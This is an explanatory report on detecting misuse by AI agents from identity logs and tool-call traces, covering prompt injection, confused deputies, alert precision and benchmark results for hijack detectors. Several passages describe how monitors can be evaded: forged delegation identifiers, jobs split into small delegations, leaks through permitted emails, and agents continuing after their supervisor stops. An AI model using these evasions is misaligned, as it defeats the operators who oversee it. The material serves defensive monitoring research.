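In one common form of misuse, a record of the delegating user can do some of the work of a task description. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its authority on their behalf. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does. If R is the set of permitted pairs of identity and resource, then

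(user, database) ∉ R, but (agent, database) ∈ R.

If the log names both the user and the agent, a monitor can check both pairs without knowing the task. This check does not help against a prompt injection if the user has access, as Maria does to payroll.

A restriction can also get lost between agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an orchestrator only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only restriction, and the sub-agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can verify the sub-agent's identity, but it can't detect that the user authorised only a summary. An investigator would need the original assignment to see the mismatch.

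Even knowing an agent's assignment may not be enough to detect misuse. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes credentials tied to a purpose, which an agent can narrow but not widen when it delegates. The paper proves that no monitor of such credentials can prevent every leak if it ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends. Such leaks can pass through destinations that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can observe. For example, the invoice agent may have to email suppliers about late payments. If it put an employee's bank details in one of those emails, the identity, recipient and task could all look right.

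### How agents' legitimate movement differs

Hopper would ignore much of what agents do. It dismisses a single login if the account or source machine is less than a week old, so it would dismiss logins by an agent instance that lasts only an hour. Once the security team approves, it can also set aside frequent connections by non-human accounts, such as the invoice agent's thousands of daily calls to the ledger. Ho and colleagues also assume that the attacker is a person moving between machines manually rather than autonomous software.

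The first of Hopper's two properties, a switch of credentials, is a poor warning sign for agents because delegation involves legitimate switches, as when the invoice agent acts for Maria or passes work to records-agent. A monitor could instead look for a switch that has no matching delegation. When Maria's agent exchanges tokens, the authorisation server can log the exchange, but an agent that copies a password from `jobs.conf` creates no comparable record. This test would work only where legitimate agents use token exchange, because in a company whose agents share passwords, every switch would lack a matching record.

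An agent can also gain access without any switch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent that has it. The second agent treats the request as legitimate and carries it out with its own credentials. The path, from invoice-agent to records-agent to payroll, looks the same as proper delegation. The paper also describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after someone has stopped their supervisor. Identity records could reveal orphaned instances more easily, because a monitor can check whether a sub-agent was active after its supervisor's end time.

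Hopper's second property, reaching something that the original requester could not, carries over to AI agents better than the first. It is essentially the confused-deputy check applied to a whole path. Hopper has to estimate a person's access from the past 30 days of logins, but a company that controls its agents' permissions could look them up.

To apply this check, the monitor must know who started the path, and Hopper infers this in a way that depends on how people work. Dropbox's employees mostly logged in directly to the server they wanted, and more than 90% of machines received logins from at most ten others. However, agents often go through shared gateways and call one another. If 30 agents call a gateway within the 24-hour window, and 30 users or agents have called each of those agents, one request from the gateway has 900 possible origins two steps back. A shorter window would help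 only a little if the calls arrive every second.

A better solution is to put an identifier for the delegation in every request, so the monitor can follow the path without having to infer it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) takes this approach and explains two ways to evade it. If agents can write their own identifiers, a compromised agent can attribute its actions to someone else's delegation, so a gateway should issue the identifiers. A dishonest insider can also split a job into many small delegations, none of which reveals the whole job.

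Speed is also a weak warning sign, since agents may legitimately cross many systems within seconds. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, an employee of the security company AttackIQ says that an attacker working through an AI agent may not look very different from a company's own agent pushing against its guardrails. He recommends looking at what happened before and after the attempted access. An investigator who did this for the 02:14 query would find that `jobs.conf` was read two minutes earlier.

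Some detectors already use this kind of context, but in a way that may not suit agents. Larroche's 2025 detector lowers the score of an unusual connection if no other unusual connection involves the same machines, because attackers tend to spread out from one machine while employees' unusual logins are scattered across the network. But a general-purpose assistant given an unfamiliar task could legitimately make a dozen new connections from one machine, and the detector would not lower their scores.

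Using a language model to analyze the records does not remove the difficulty. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks such as finding lateral movement in system logs from 51 scenarios. The models did well at spotting stolen data, but in the other tasks they often reported harmless activity as an attack. Their explanations suggest that they treated unusual names and large volumes of activity as signs of an attack, and a busy agent can produce both during routine work.

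## Why can most alerts be false even when the detector is accurate?

Suppose the invoice company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, where a session is one run of an agent on one task, and 10 of those sessions are misuse. The company's monitor catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. On an average day it raises 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so an analyst who opens an alert has a 1 in 12 chance of finding misuse.

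The monitor still classifies 99% of all sessions correctly. But a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.9% of them correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when misuse is rare.

### The precision formula

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the base rate b (the share of sessions that are misuse), the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. Of N sessions, N·b are misuse, and the monitor flags N·b·d of them. The other N·(1 − b) are harmless, and it flags N·(1 − b)·f of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts, N cancels:

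precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

= (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

Half the alerts are correct when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires a false-positive rate of b·d / (1 − b). That is about 0.09%, or one-eleventh of the monitor's 1%.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |
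| 0.09% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

Improving the detection rate does much less. If the monitor caught all 10 misuse sessions, its precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

The base rate of 0.1% is invented, and surveys of companies can't supply a real one. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a Salt Labs survey in which half of more than 380 professionals had confirmed or suspected an unintended or unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. That figure is a share of organisations, while the base rate is a share of sessions. If the invoice company had one misuse session a week, the base rate would be 1 in 70,000, and only about one alert in 780 would be correct.

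Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example is a small site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 0.002%, and it was even lower among the Los Alamos logins. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At 0.1%, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms would be correct.

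All the anomaly detectors in the studies Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times his target. The best detectors of known attacks came close to it. Even 50% precision may not be enough in practice, because research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would already have lost faith in an alarm that was false half the time.

### Unusual but harmless

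Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in 2010 that even a good model of normal activity would not prevent false alarms, because an anomaly detector looks for unusual activity rather than malicious activity. Machine learning works well when it has examples of each category it must recognise, as a spam filter does. An anomaly detector usually learns from normal activity alone and has to treat everything else as suspect. Network traffic is so varied that harmless novelties turn up constantly. Sommer and Paxson called the difference between unusual activity and an attack a "semantic gap", and the operator has to work out which alerts are attacks.

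The false-positive rate in the formula has a floor because some harmless sessions are unusual. Suppose staff make enough odd requests that 2% of the invoice company's harmless sessions are unusual. A perfect detector of unusual sessions would flag all 200 of them. Even if every misuse session were also unusual, and so flagged, the detector's precision would be under 5%. A better baseline could not raise it without more information about what the agents were meant to be doing.

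Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, found much the same in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alerts. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. They attribute most of these false positives to "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database.

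An agent could trigger an alert for a benign reason, such as querying payroll for the first time because Maria asked it to investigate a duplicate payment. The monitor would be correct to flag the query as unusual.

### The cost to analysts

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the invoice company's 109 daily alerts take about 18 hours, nearly 17 of them spent on false alarms. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming.

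Analysts who see mostly false alarms may stop acting on the real ones. The same paper describes the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool found the attackers' malware and raised an alarm. One team passed the alarm to another, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off.

In a 2019 study, Kokulu and colleagues found that staff in operations centres did not consider false alarms a significant problem. Others disagree, perhaps partly because they define false alarms differently. An analyst who counts benign triggers as correct alarms will report far fewer false ones, even though benign triggers still take time to check.

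Closing an alert correctly is also easier than understanding it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts at a European operations centre six cases built from the centre's own alarms. The analysts' verdicts were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. If the results of this small study hold at other centres, many teams will struggle to prevent repeat false alarms, because they have to know why an alarm was false before they can adjust the rule behind it.

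Newer evidence about agents comes mostly from companies that sell monitoring. In the Abnormal AI survey of November 2026, nearly half of respondents rated their organisations "not at all effective" at baselining agents. Asked about obstacles to wider use of baselines, respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity, according to Help Net Security. Just over half said dealing with a behavioural anomaly of any kind, from detection to repair, typically took at least four hours.

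Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. IT Brew reports that 87% of respondents said their organisations had baselining mostly or fully in operation, yet only about half had baselines for agents. About 72% felt better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people, although more of them kept baselines for user sign-ins.

The sponsor also gains from the headline result. Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite* (2026) describes the company's September launch of a product that monitors agents for unexpected behaviour. The survey is reasonable evidence that many security teams feel unprepared, but it can't give values for b, d or f.

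### Combining, ranking and grouping

One way to address the base-rate problem is to alert only when two detectors both flag a session. Suppose each has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, together they flag 81% of misuse and 0.01% of harmless sessions. The company then gets 8.1 correct alerts and one false alert a day, a precision of 89%.

Signals about an agent are often correlated, though. Maria's single request could cause a first query to payroll, a high surprise score and an unusual order of calls. Let c be the share of the first detector's false alarms that the second detector repeats. The combined false-positive rate is then f·c:

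| Share of false alarms repeated (c) | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 | 89% |
| 10% | 10 | 45% |
| 50% | 50 | 14% |
| 100% | 100 | 7.5% |

For half the alerts to be correct, the second detector can repeat at most about 8% of the first one's false alarms, so the two detectors' false alarms should have different causes. Checking for a certificate used from the wrong machine works well alongside a surprise score, because an odd request from Maria could raise the score but would not move the agent's certificate to another machine.

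Another approach is to rank sessions, as Gutflaish and colleagues do with database activity, and show an analyst only the 20 most suspicious each day. This is equivalent to setting a stricter threshold. If there were 10 misuse sessions a day and 6 of them were among the 20, precision would be 30%, and the detection rate would fall from 90% to 60%. Even a perfect ranking would have a precision of only 50%, because only 10 of the 20 sessions could be misuse.

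Grouping alerts by identity can reduce the share that are false when misuse is concentrated in a few identities. Axelsson conceded that his scenario might not suit the detection of stolen identities, since an intruder using someone else's account would probably leave many records instead of a few. Suppose the 10,000 sessions belong to 500 agents with 20 sessions each, and one hijacked agent accounts for all 10 misuse sessions. If the company opens a case whenever an agent has at least three alerts in a day, it will almost certainly catch the hijacked agent. If false alarms are independent, a harmless agent has only a 0.1% chance of three or more in a day, so the other 499 agents produce about one false case every two days. Two-thirds of the cases are then correct, even though the detector still has a 1% false-positive rate.

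Correlation between false alarms weakens this result too. If the day's 100 false alarms all came from five agents that had just taken on new work, each of the five would get a case, and only one case in six would be correct. The analyst would still find 6 cases much easier to handle than 109 separate alerts, because one explanation could close 20 alerts at once.

The rule fails if misuse is spread across many agents. If 10 hijacked agents each misused their access once, the rule would have about a 1.4% chance of catching any given one. It also delays the response, since the company waits for the third alert before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting policies as an alternative to acting on every signal. Waiting is better suited to an intruder who works by hand than to an agent that can empty a database between its first and third alerts.

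### Cheap automatic responses

The company could also accept low precision and reduce the harm each false alarm causes. At 8.3% precision, there are about 11 false alerts for each correct one, so an automatic response is worthwhile if it prevents more than 11 times as much harm in one real case as it causes in one false alarm.

Revoking invoice-agent's credential might not pass that test, because 100 wrong revocations a day would stop the company from paying its suppliers. Holding a single payroll query until Maria confirms it probably would pass. If each confirmation takes her or a colleague 30 seconds, 109 of them take under an hour. But people who confirm harmless requests all day may start to approve them without reading, which would lower the detection rate. Maria may also approve a query caused by a prompt injection because it seems to belong to her task.

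In a Salt Labs survey reported by ITPro, only 17.5% of organisations could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most operations centres avoid automated decisions that could disrupt business, because their tools raise so many false alarms. Those centres would have more reason to trust an automated response that delays one query than one that shuts down an agent.

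### What verified identity changes

Verified identities make each alert quicker to investigate. If the analyst could see at once which instance acted, for whom and on what task, and needed three minutes per alert instead of ten, the day's alerts would take about five and a half hours instead of 18. But 10 of the company's 10,000 sessions would still be misuse, and precision would still be 8.3%.

Investigators seem to have plenty of time to save. Only 12.5% of respondents in the Salt Labs survey could consistently trace an agent's full path from instruction to outcome, and more than six in ten expected to need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what one agent did the previous day. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) covers a Trellix survey of 600 security chiefs, who reported taking about seven hours to detect an insider incident and eight more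 to respond. Of these, 79% said AI makes such incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. Both sponsors sell security products, and neither survey compared companies with and without verified agent identities.

The grouping rule also depends on each agent having its own identity. If all 500 agents shared svc-finance, their alerts would form one very large case every day. For agents that run only once, the company would have to group alerts by owner, delegating user or agent type instead, which the attributes in each record allow.

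Separate identities can also raise the detection rate, but they improve precision less. When four copies of the invoice agent shared a name, one copy's extra reads put the shared count 2 standard deviations above average. In that copy's own record, the same reads are 4 standard deviations above average. If counts are normally distributed and the alert threshold is 3 standard deviations, separate names raise the chance of catching that copy from 16% to 84%. But the monitor now checks four records every hour instead of one, so it also raises four times as many false alarms. The ratio of correct alerts to false ones therefore improves by only about a third.

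### Language models as triage analysts

A company could give the 109 alerts to a language model and have its analysts read only those the model labels real. In the formula, the model is a second detector, so the result depends on how many of the first detector's false alarms it also labels real.

*From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared three models with two conventional tools on 75 login scenarios. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 88.2% of the anomalous scenarios, while the conventional tools caught 31.4% and 25.5%. The published rates imply that 51 scenarios were anomalous and that Llama wrongly flagged 2 of the 24 normal ones, or 8.3%. Another model often failed to answer in the required format, so a person would have to handle those alerts.

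If Llama performed equally well on the invoice company's alerts, it would pass on about 8 of the 9 correct ones and 8 of the 100 false ones. Precision would rise from 8.3% to 49%, and the analysts would read 16 alerts a day instead of 109, but Llama would wrongly dismiss about one misuse session a day. If it checked all 10,000 sessions on its own, it would flag more than 800 harmless ones and have a precision of about 1%.

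The first of those estimates is probably too favourable, because the company's false alarms are sessions that the first detector picked out as strange, not ordinary ones. In the benchmark by Anand and colleagues, which included alert triage, the models treated unusual names and busy activity as suspicious, which suggests that they would flag many of these false alarms too. If a model also flagged half of the 100 false alarms, precision would be only about 14%.

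Models may be more useful for explaining alerts than for dismissing them. When the models in the benchmark correctly identified an attack, their explanations usually covered the key behaviour without adding false details. Such explanations could help analysts like those who reached the right verdict but gave the wrong cause. Some models did better on every task when given a more compact version of the log, and larger models did not always outperform smaller ones.

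Neither study measured analysts' workload in a live operation, so the hours saved are unknown. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and current models may well judge alerts better. Showing this will take much larger tests, because two mistakes in 24 normal scenarios are consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 27%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector stays below the 0.09% the invoice company needs, a tester would have to run about 3,300 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

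## How well do agent detectors perform in tests, and what happens when agents change?

Most published tests of agent detectors use traces instead of identity logs. A trace records one session's tool calls, usually with the name of each tool, the values the agent passed to it and the text it returned. A trace of the invoice agent would contain the wording of the invoice and the full payment request, while the payroll database's log would contain little more than the time, the agent's name, the table and the number of rows.

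The results therefore apply only partly to identity logs. They are a reasonable guide for detectors that use just the names, order and number of tool calls, because a company could build something similar from its identity logs. Detectors that read the text have information that most identity logs omit, so a monitor of those logs would probably do worse. Identity logs also contain evidence that the traces lack, such as the machine, the delegating user, and months of activity under one verified name, and tests on traces can't measure how much that evidence would help.

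### An audit of eleven evaluations

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations found through targeted searches. In the test sets that mixed harmless and bad sessions, 16% to 86% of sessions were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share. Six evaluations did not check whether a detector still worked on data from a second benchmark. Only one of the eleven included attackers who adapt to the detector.

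The researchers then tested several detectors on two benchmarks. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) presents 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. A prompt injection hijacks the agent in 5,536 of them, and in another 1,500 the agent resists the injection. A further 1,500 are "hard negatives", harmless sessions that look like attacks. *DriftNet* (2026), which trains a detector on this data, gives the example of an agent handling a genuine email that contains a security warning. Even the language model that Pinjari used to screen the data misclassified hard negatives as attacks.

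The other benchmark, AgentDojo, includes recorded runs of real models on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Abbasi and colleagues used 392 harmless runs and 2,294 in which the attack succeeded. Of the runs with successful attacks, 81% came from one version of GPT-4o.

The researchers measured how well each detector ranks sessions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare attacks are or on the alert threshold.

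These are the results on AgentDrift. The researchers set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data. The language-model monitor in the last row had no training on either benchmark and used its own decision rule.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
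| Behaviour model | Ten features, such as the number of calls and of different tools | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined model | The same features, and how often the agent called each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | The same features, and the order of the tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Text model | Every word in the trace | 0.999 | 76.3% | None of 825 | At least 77% |
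| Language-model monitor | The user's request and the agent's actions | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

### Mostly false alerts from a good ranking

The combined model has an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision is only 0.076 when 2% of sessions are attacks. In 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, it would raise about 203 alerts, of which 15 would be correct. Precision is low because of the base-rate problem, which gets worse as attacks become rarer. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, as at the invoice company, only one alert in 250 would be correct.

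Precision also depends heavily on what the harmless sessions are like. The combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative. A company whose staff make odder requests could therefore get about three times as many false alerts per correct one as another company with the same detector and the same attack rate.

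### Why new tools cause false alarms

All the tools in that test also appeared in the training data. To simulate unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of AgentDrift's 103 tools from the trained detectors. This is roughly what happens when a company gives its agents new tools without updating the monitor.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | Harmless sessions flagged, all tools known | Harmless sessions flagged, no tools known |
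|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The best of the three detectors became the worst. Their ranking had already begun to change when about half of the calls went to unknown tools, so a company could have this problem without replacing every tool.

The cause is an input that the detectors never met in training. The combined model adds up evidence roughly like this:

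log-odds of an attack = evidence from behaviour + evidence from tool counts + a constant

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the session is an attack. If all the tools are new, the count for every known tool is zero. No training session looked like that, but the model still adds the same amount to the log-odds of every such session. When the researchers removed a whole domain's tools from the training data, this amount was between 1.65 and 1.90, which multiplied the odds of an attack by between five and seven and moved both harmless and attacked sessions towards the threshold.

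The sequence model fails in a similar way. It has a placeholder for unknown tools, but the training data contained none, so the model never learned how to treat it. The placeholder's effect on the score is more or less accidental, and here it moved the scores of harmless sessions far towards the attack side.

Dropout largely fixes this. During training, the researchers replaced each tool name with the placeholder 20% of the time, so the sequence model learned to work without some of the names. It then flagged only 5.3% to 7.0% of harmless sessions, however many tools they hid. It also slightly outperformed the original model when all the tools were known. But its AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794, because dropout can't restore the information a familiar tool name provides.

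Detectors can do worse on new kinds of work even without such a gap in training. Another of the detectors turns the text of each step into numbers that reflect its meaning, so it can process tool names it hasn't seen before. The researchers trained it on four domains and tested it on the fifth. When the new domain was medicine, coding or web browsing, it flagged between 4.6% and 10.6% of harmless sessions, compared with 0.1% in the ordinary test. When the new domain was banking, it instead missed most attacks, catching only 34.5%.

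A company could respond by recalibrating, which means choosing a new threshold from recent sessions. In one test, the threshold was reset using 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain to restore the original alert rate. This lowered the combined model's false-positive rate to between 22% and 31% on average. However, at a 2% attack rate, the recalibrated sequence model caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. Moving the threshold changes how many alerts analysts receive but not how the model ranks sessions, so harmless sessions may still rank above attacks.

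These failures may be milder elsewhere, because AgentDrift is an extreme case in which the five domains share no tools. In tests that held out one group of AgentDojo tasks at a time, the combined model did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour model.

### A second benchmark

The trained detectors did much worse when the researchers moved them from AgentDrift to AgentDojo. Their AUROCs were between 0.473 and 0.520, about the same as guessing. The combined model flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of compromised ones.

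The same kinds of detector could detect the attacks in AgentDojo when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, with AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996. Unknown tools probably explain part of the AgentDrift-trained detectors' failure on AgentDojo, since only 7.5% of AgentDojo's tool calls went to tools in the AgentDrift training data. But the text model also failed, although it had been nearly perfect on AgentDrift.

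The text model had apparently learned how the benchmark's sessions were written. The string "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary harmless training sessions and in under 5% of its attacked ones, and many other words gave similar clues. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attackers' text occurred in 99.6% of compromised runs and in no harmless ones. A detector can do very well on either benchmark by recognising such phrases, which a real attacker need not use. Recorded attacks are also an easier test than a determined attacker, who can influence some of the features that detectors rely on.

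The language-model monitor, AlignmentCheck, did transfer. Meta released it as part of a set of defences for agents. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The model's input excludes the text that tools return, so it does not contain the injection itself. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck's AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

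Even so, with Llama it flagged 17.3% of harmless runs, for a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude it flagged only 3.8%, for a precision of 32%. But on AgentDrift the Claude version flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions, and its precision fell to 5.4%. So a company couldn't have predicted its false-alarm rate from one benchmark, even with a monitor that needs no training. Meta had already evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may be somewhat inflated.

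The monitor depends on information that an identity log may not contain. It needs the user's request, and it did worse on AgentDrift when the researchers hid the tool names. If the payroll database records only that invoice-agent read 40 rows, a language model has nothing to compare the query with. A task field such as "duplicate payment to employee 4471" would supply some of the missing information.

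### New tasks and the value of text

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) gives a better idea of how much worse a detector performs without the text. It examines calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and tools. The main data set has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions on 80 tasks. One version of the detector uses metadata (the tool's name, a fingerprint of the values the agent passed, and the length of the response). Another uses the text of those values and of the response.

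Zavrak tested both versions on two splits of the data. The random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test data, while the task-disjoint split keeps all sessions from a task in one or the other.

| Detector's information | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Much of the apparent skill of detectors that used metadata came from recognising tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn which combinations of tools tended to accompany attacks in its training data, but this doesn't help with tasks it has not seen. Detectors that used text also lost some of their advantage on unseen tasks, but much less.

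Abbasi and colleagues found that new tasks made almost no difference on AgentDrift. The results are compatible because all the tasks in an AgentDrift domain share one set of tools, so a new task brings no new tools. This suggests that a new kind of invoice would affect the invoice company's monitor less than a new payment system would.

Metadata is close to what an identity log contains, so an AUROC of 0.640 is discouraging. But that score applies to attacks that mainly changed the values passed to a tool or the response it returned, while the agent called its usual tools. Changing the bank account in a payment request would be a similar attack. The payroll query is different because metadata would show the invoice agent using a resource it had never used before.

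Some attacks were hard to detect even with text. In one run, the detector caught 87% of the attacks that altered both the values and the response, but only 37% of those that altered the values alone. The best detector, which combined many decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.975 and flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only about 21% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks. On a second data set with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784.

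These figures may still be too high. All the attacks in the main data set targeted one language model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so a text detector could have partly learned to recognize that model's writing style. Zavrak checked that metadata did not reveal which model had produced a session, but could not rule out that the text did.

### Training on harmless sessions alone

A company has plenty of harmless sessions and few confirmed attacks, so it would prefer a detector that needs only harmless ones. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for systems in which several agents work together. The detector turns each session into a graph, with steps as nodes and with edges for their order, the flow of data and delegation between agents. It learns 150 typical patterns from 4,494 harmless sessions, then scores a new session by its distance from the nearest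 pattern.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 patterns with a single average, the share of anomalies caught fell from about 95% to 66%. An average of very different kinds of harmless work may not resemble any of them. A single baseline for everything a general office assistant does would have the same problem.

The full detector flagged 5 of 562 harmless sessions (0.89%). It caught every anomaly in two of its three test sets and 82.7% in the third. There, it caught 74% of the attacks that reached the agent through material the agent read, which are the closest to an instruction hidden in an invoice. If the detector's overall results held for the invoice company, about 9% of its alerts would be correct.

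But the harmless sessions came from one collection and the anomalies from three others, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the collections apart, much as the text model learned AgentDrift's wording. The researchers removed some obvious clues, such as raw text, from the detectors they compared it with. A convincing test would still need harmless and attacked sessions from the same agents.

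In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) also trained a detector on good sessions. It caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside data sets. Neither set contained normal sessions, so the tests didn't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged every session would have caught 100% of the failures.

### Profiles of individual identities

Most of these tests treat each session separately. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) includes the closest test of an identity baseline. It joins short AgentDojo runs into longer sessions for twelve simulated users, each with their own mix of email, calendar and file tasks. One of its detectors learns a profile for each user from 24 harmless sessions, then compares the last 20 calls with that profile, using the frequency of each tool, the variety of values passed to it and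 the timing of calls.

When an attacker hijacked part of an otherwise normal session, detectors of this kind caught only 7% to 12% of the hijacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Flagging sessions at random at the same rate would have caught 5%. Checking each call against a plan drawn from the user's request caught 76%.

A likely reason is that a hijack adds only a few calls to a window of 20, and the rest look normal. A profile of averages is better suited to detecting large or lasting changes. The surprise score described earlier applies to one call at a time, so it might do better when a hijacked agent uses a new resource, but Shavit did not test that. The users were also simulated, and real people may be more or less regular than simulated ones.

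The four main studies are informative about different things:

| Study | Most informative about | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues | Rare attacks, new tools and a second benchmark | No attackers who adapt |
| Zavrak | New tasks, and text compared with metadata | All main attacks targeted one model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Detection without examples of attacks | Harmless and anomalous sessions from different sources |
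| Shavit | Profiles of individual identities | Simulated users |

None of them measured a detector on a company's live agents, where the tools and tasks keep changing.

### How legitimate agents change

For the invoice agent, a legitimate departure from the baseline might come from any of these changes:

| Change | Possible effect on the records | Who would know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent reads two purchase orders per invoice instead of one | The company, if the model's provider announces it |
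| New prompt | The agent checks the vendor registry before every payment | The agent's owner |
| New tool | The agent calls a currency converter that the monitor has never seen | The agent's owner |
| New task | The agent looks up bank details for expense claims | Whoever assigned the task |

The model is the hardest of these to track because the provider controls it and can update it without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

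A model's behaviour may change even when its name includes a date. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o. The effect it was measuring appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, which is plausible but inferred from one case.

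A smaller difference is harder to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day, but the function the model wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests that the infrastructure changed without notice, but language models can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that one model gave a different answer 2.8% of the time when the same version was asked again, and another did so 7.0% of the time. These studies looked mainly at answers, so they don't show how much an agent's pattern of tool calls would change.

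A monitor with an outdated baseline may raise false alarms, or it may raise no alarms and give what *Recursive Governance* (2026) calls a false sense of coverage. For example, an old threshold may be too loose for a new model that behaves more consistently than the previous one.

### Updating the baseline

The simplest remedy is for the company to log each agent's model version, a hash of its prompt and its list of approved tools. If 40 alerts begin at 09:00 and the analyst can see that a new prompt went live at the same time, the prompt change is an obvious explanation to check.

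Version records won't reveal a silent update, so the company also has to test the agent's behaviour. *RADE* (2026) proposes comparing two versions on a fixed set of requests:

D = P(g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x))

Here x is a request, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions choose, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. If the outcome changes for 18 of the company's 200 test invoices, D is 9%. If two runs of the old version on the same invoices differ on only 6, or 3%, most of the 9% probably comes from the update. Someone can read the 18 cases and decide whether the changes are improvements.

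The measure misses changes within an outcome, such as a payment request for the wrong amount, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well. It also recommends a fresh set of requests that differ from the usual ones, because a fixed set grows less like the agent's current work over time.

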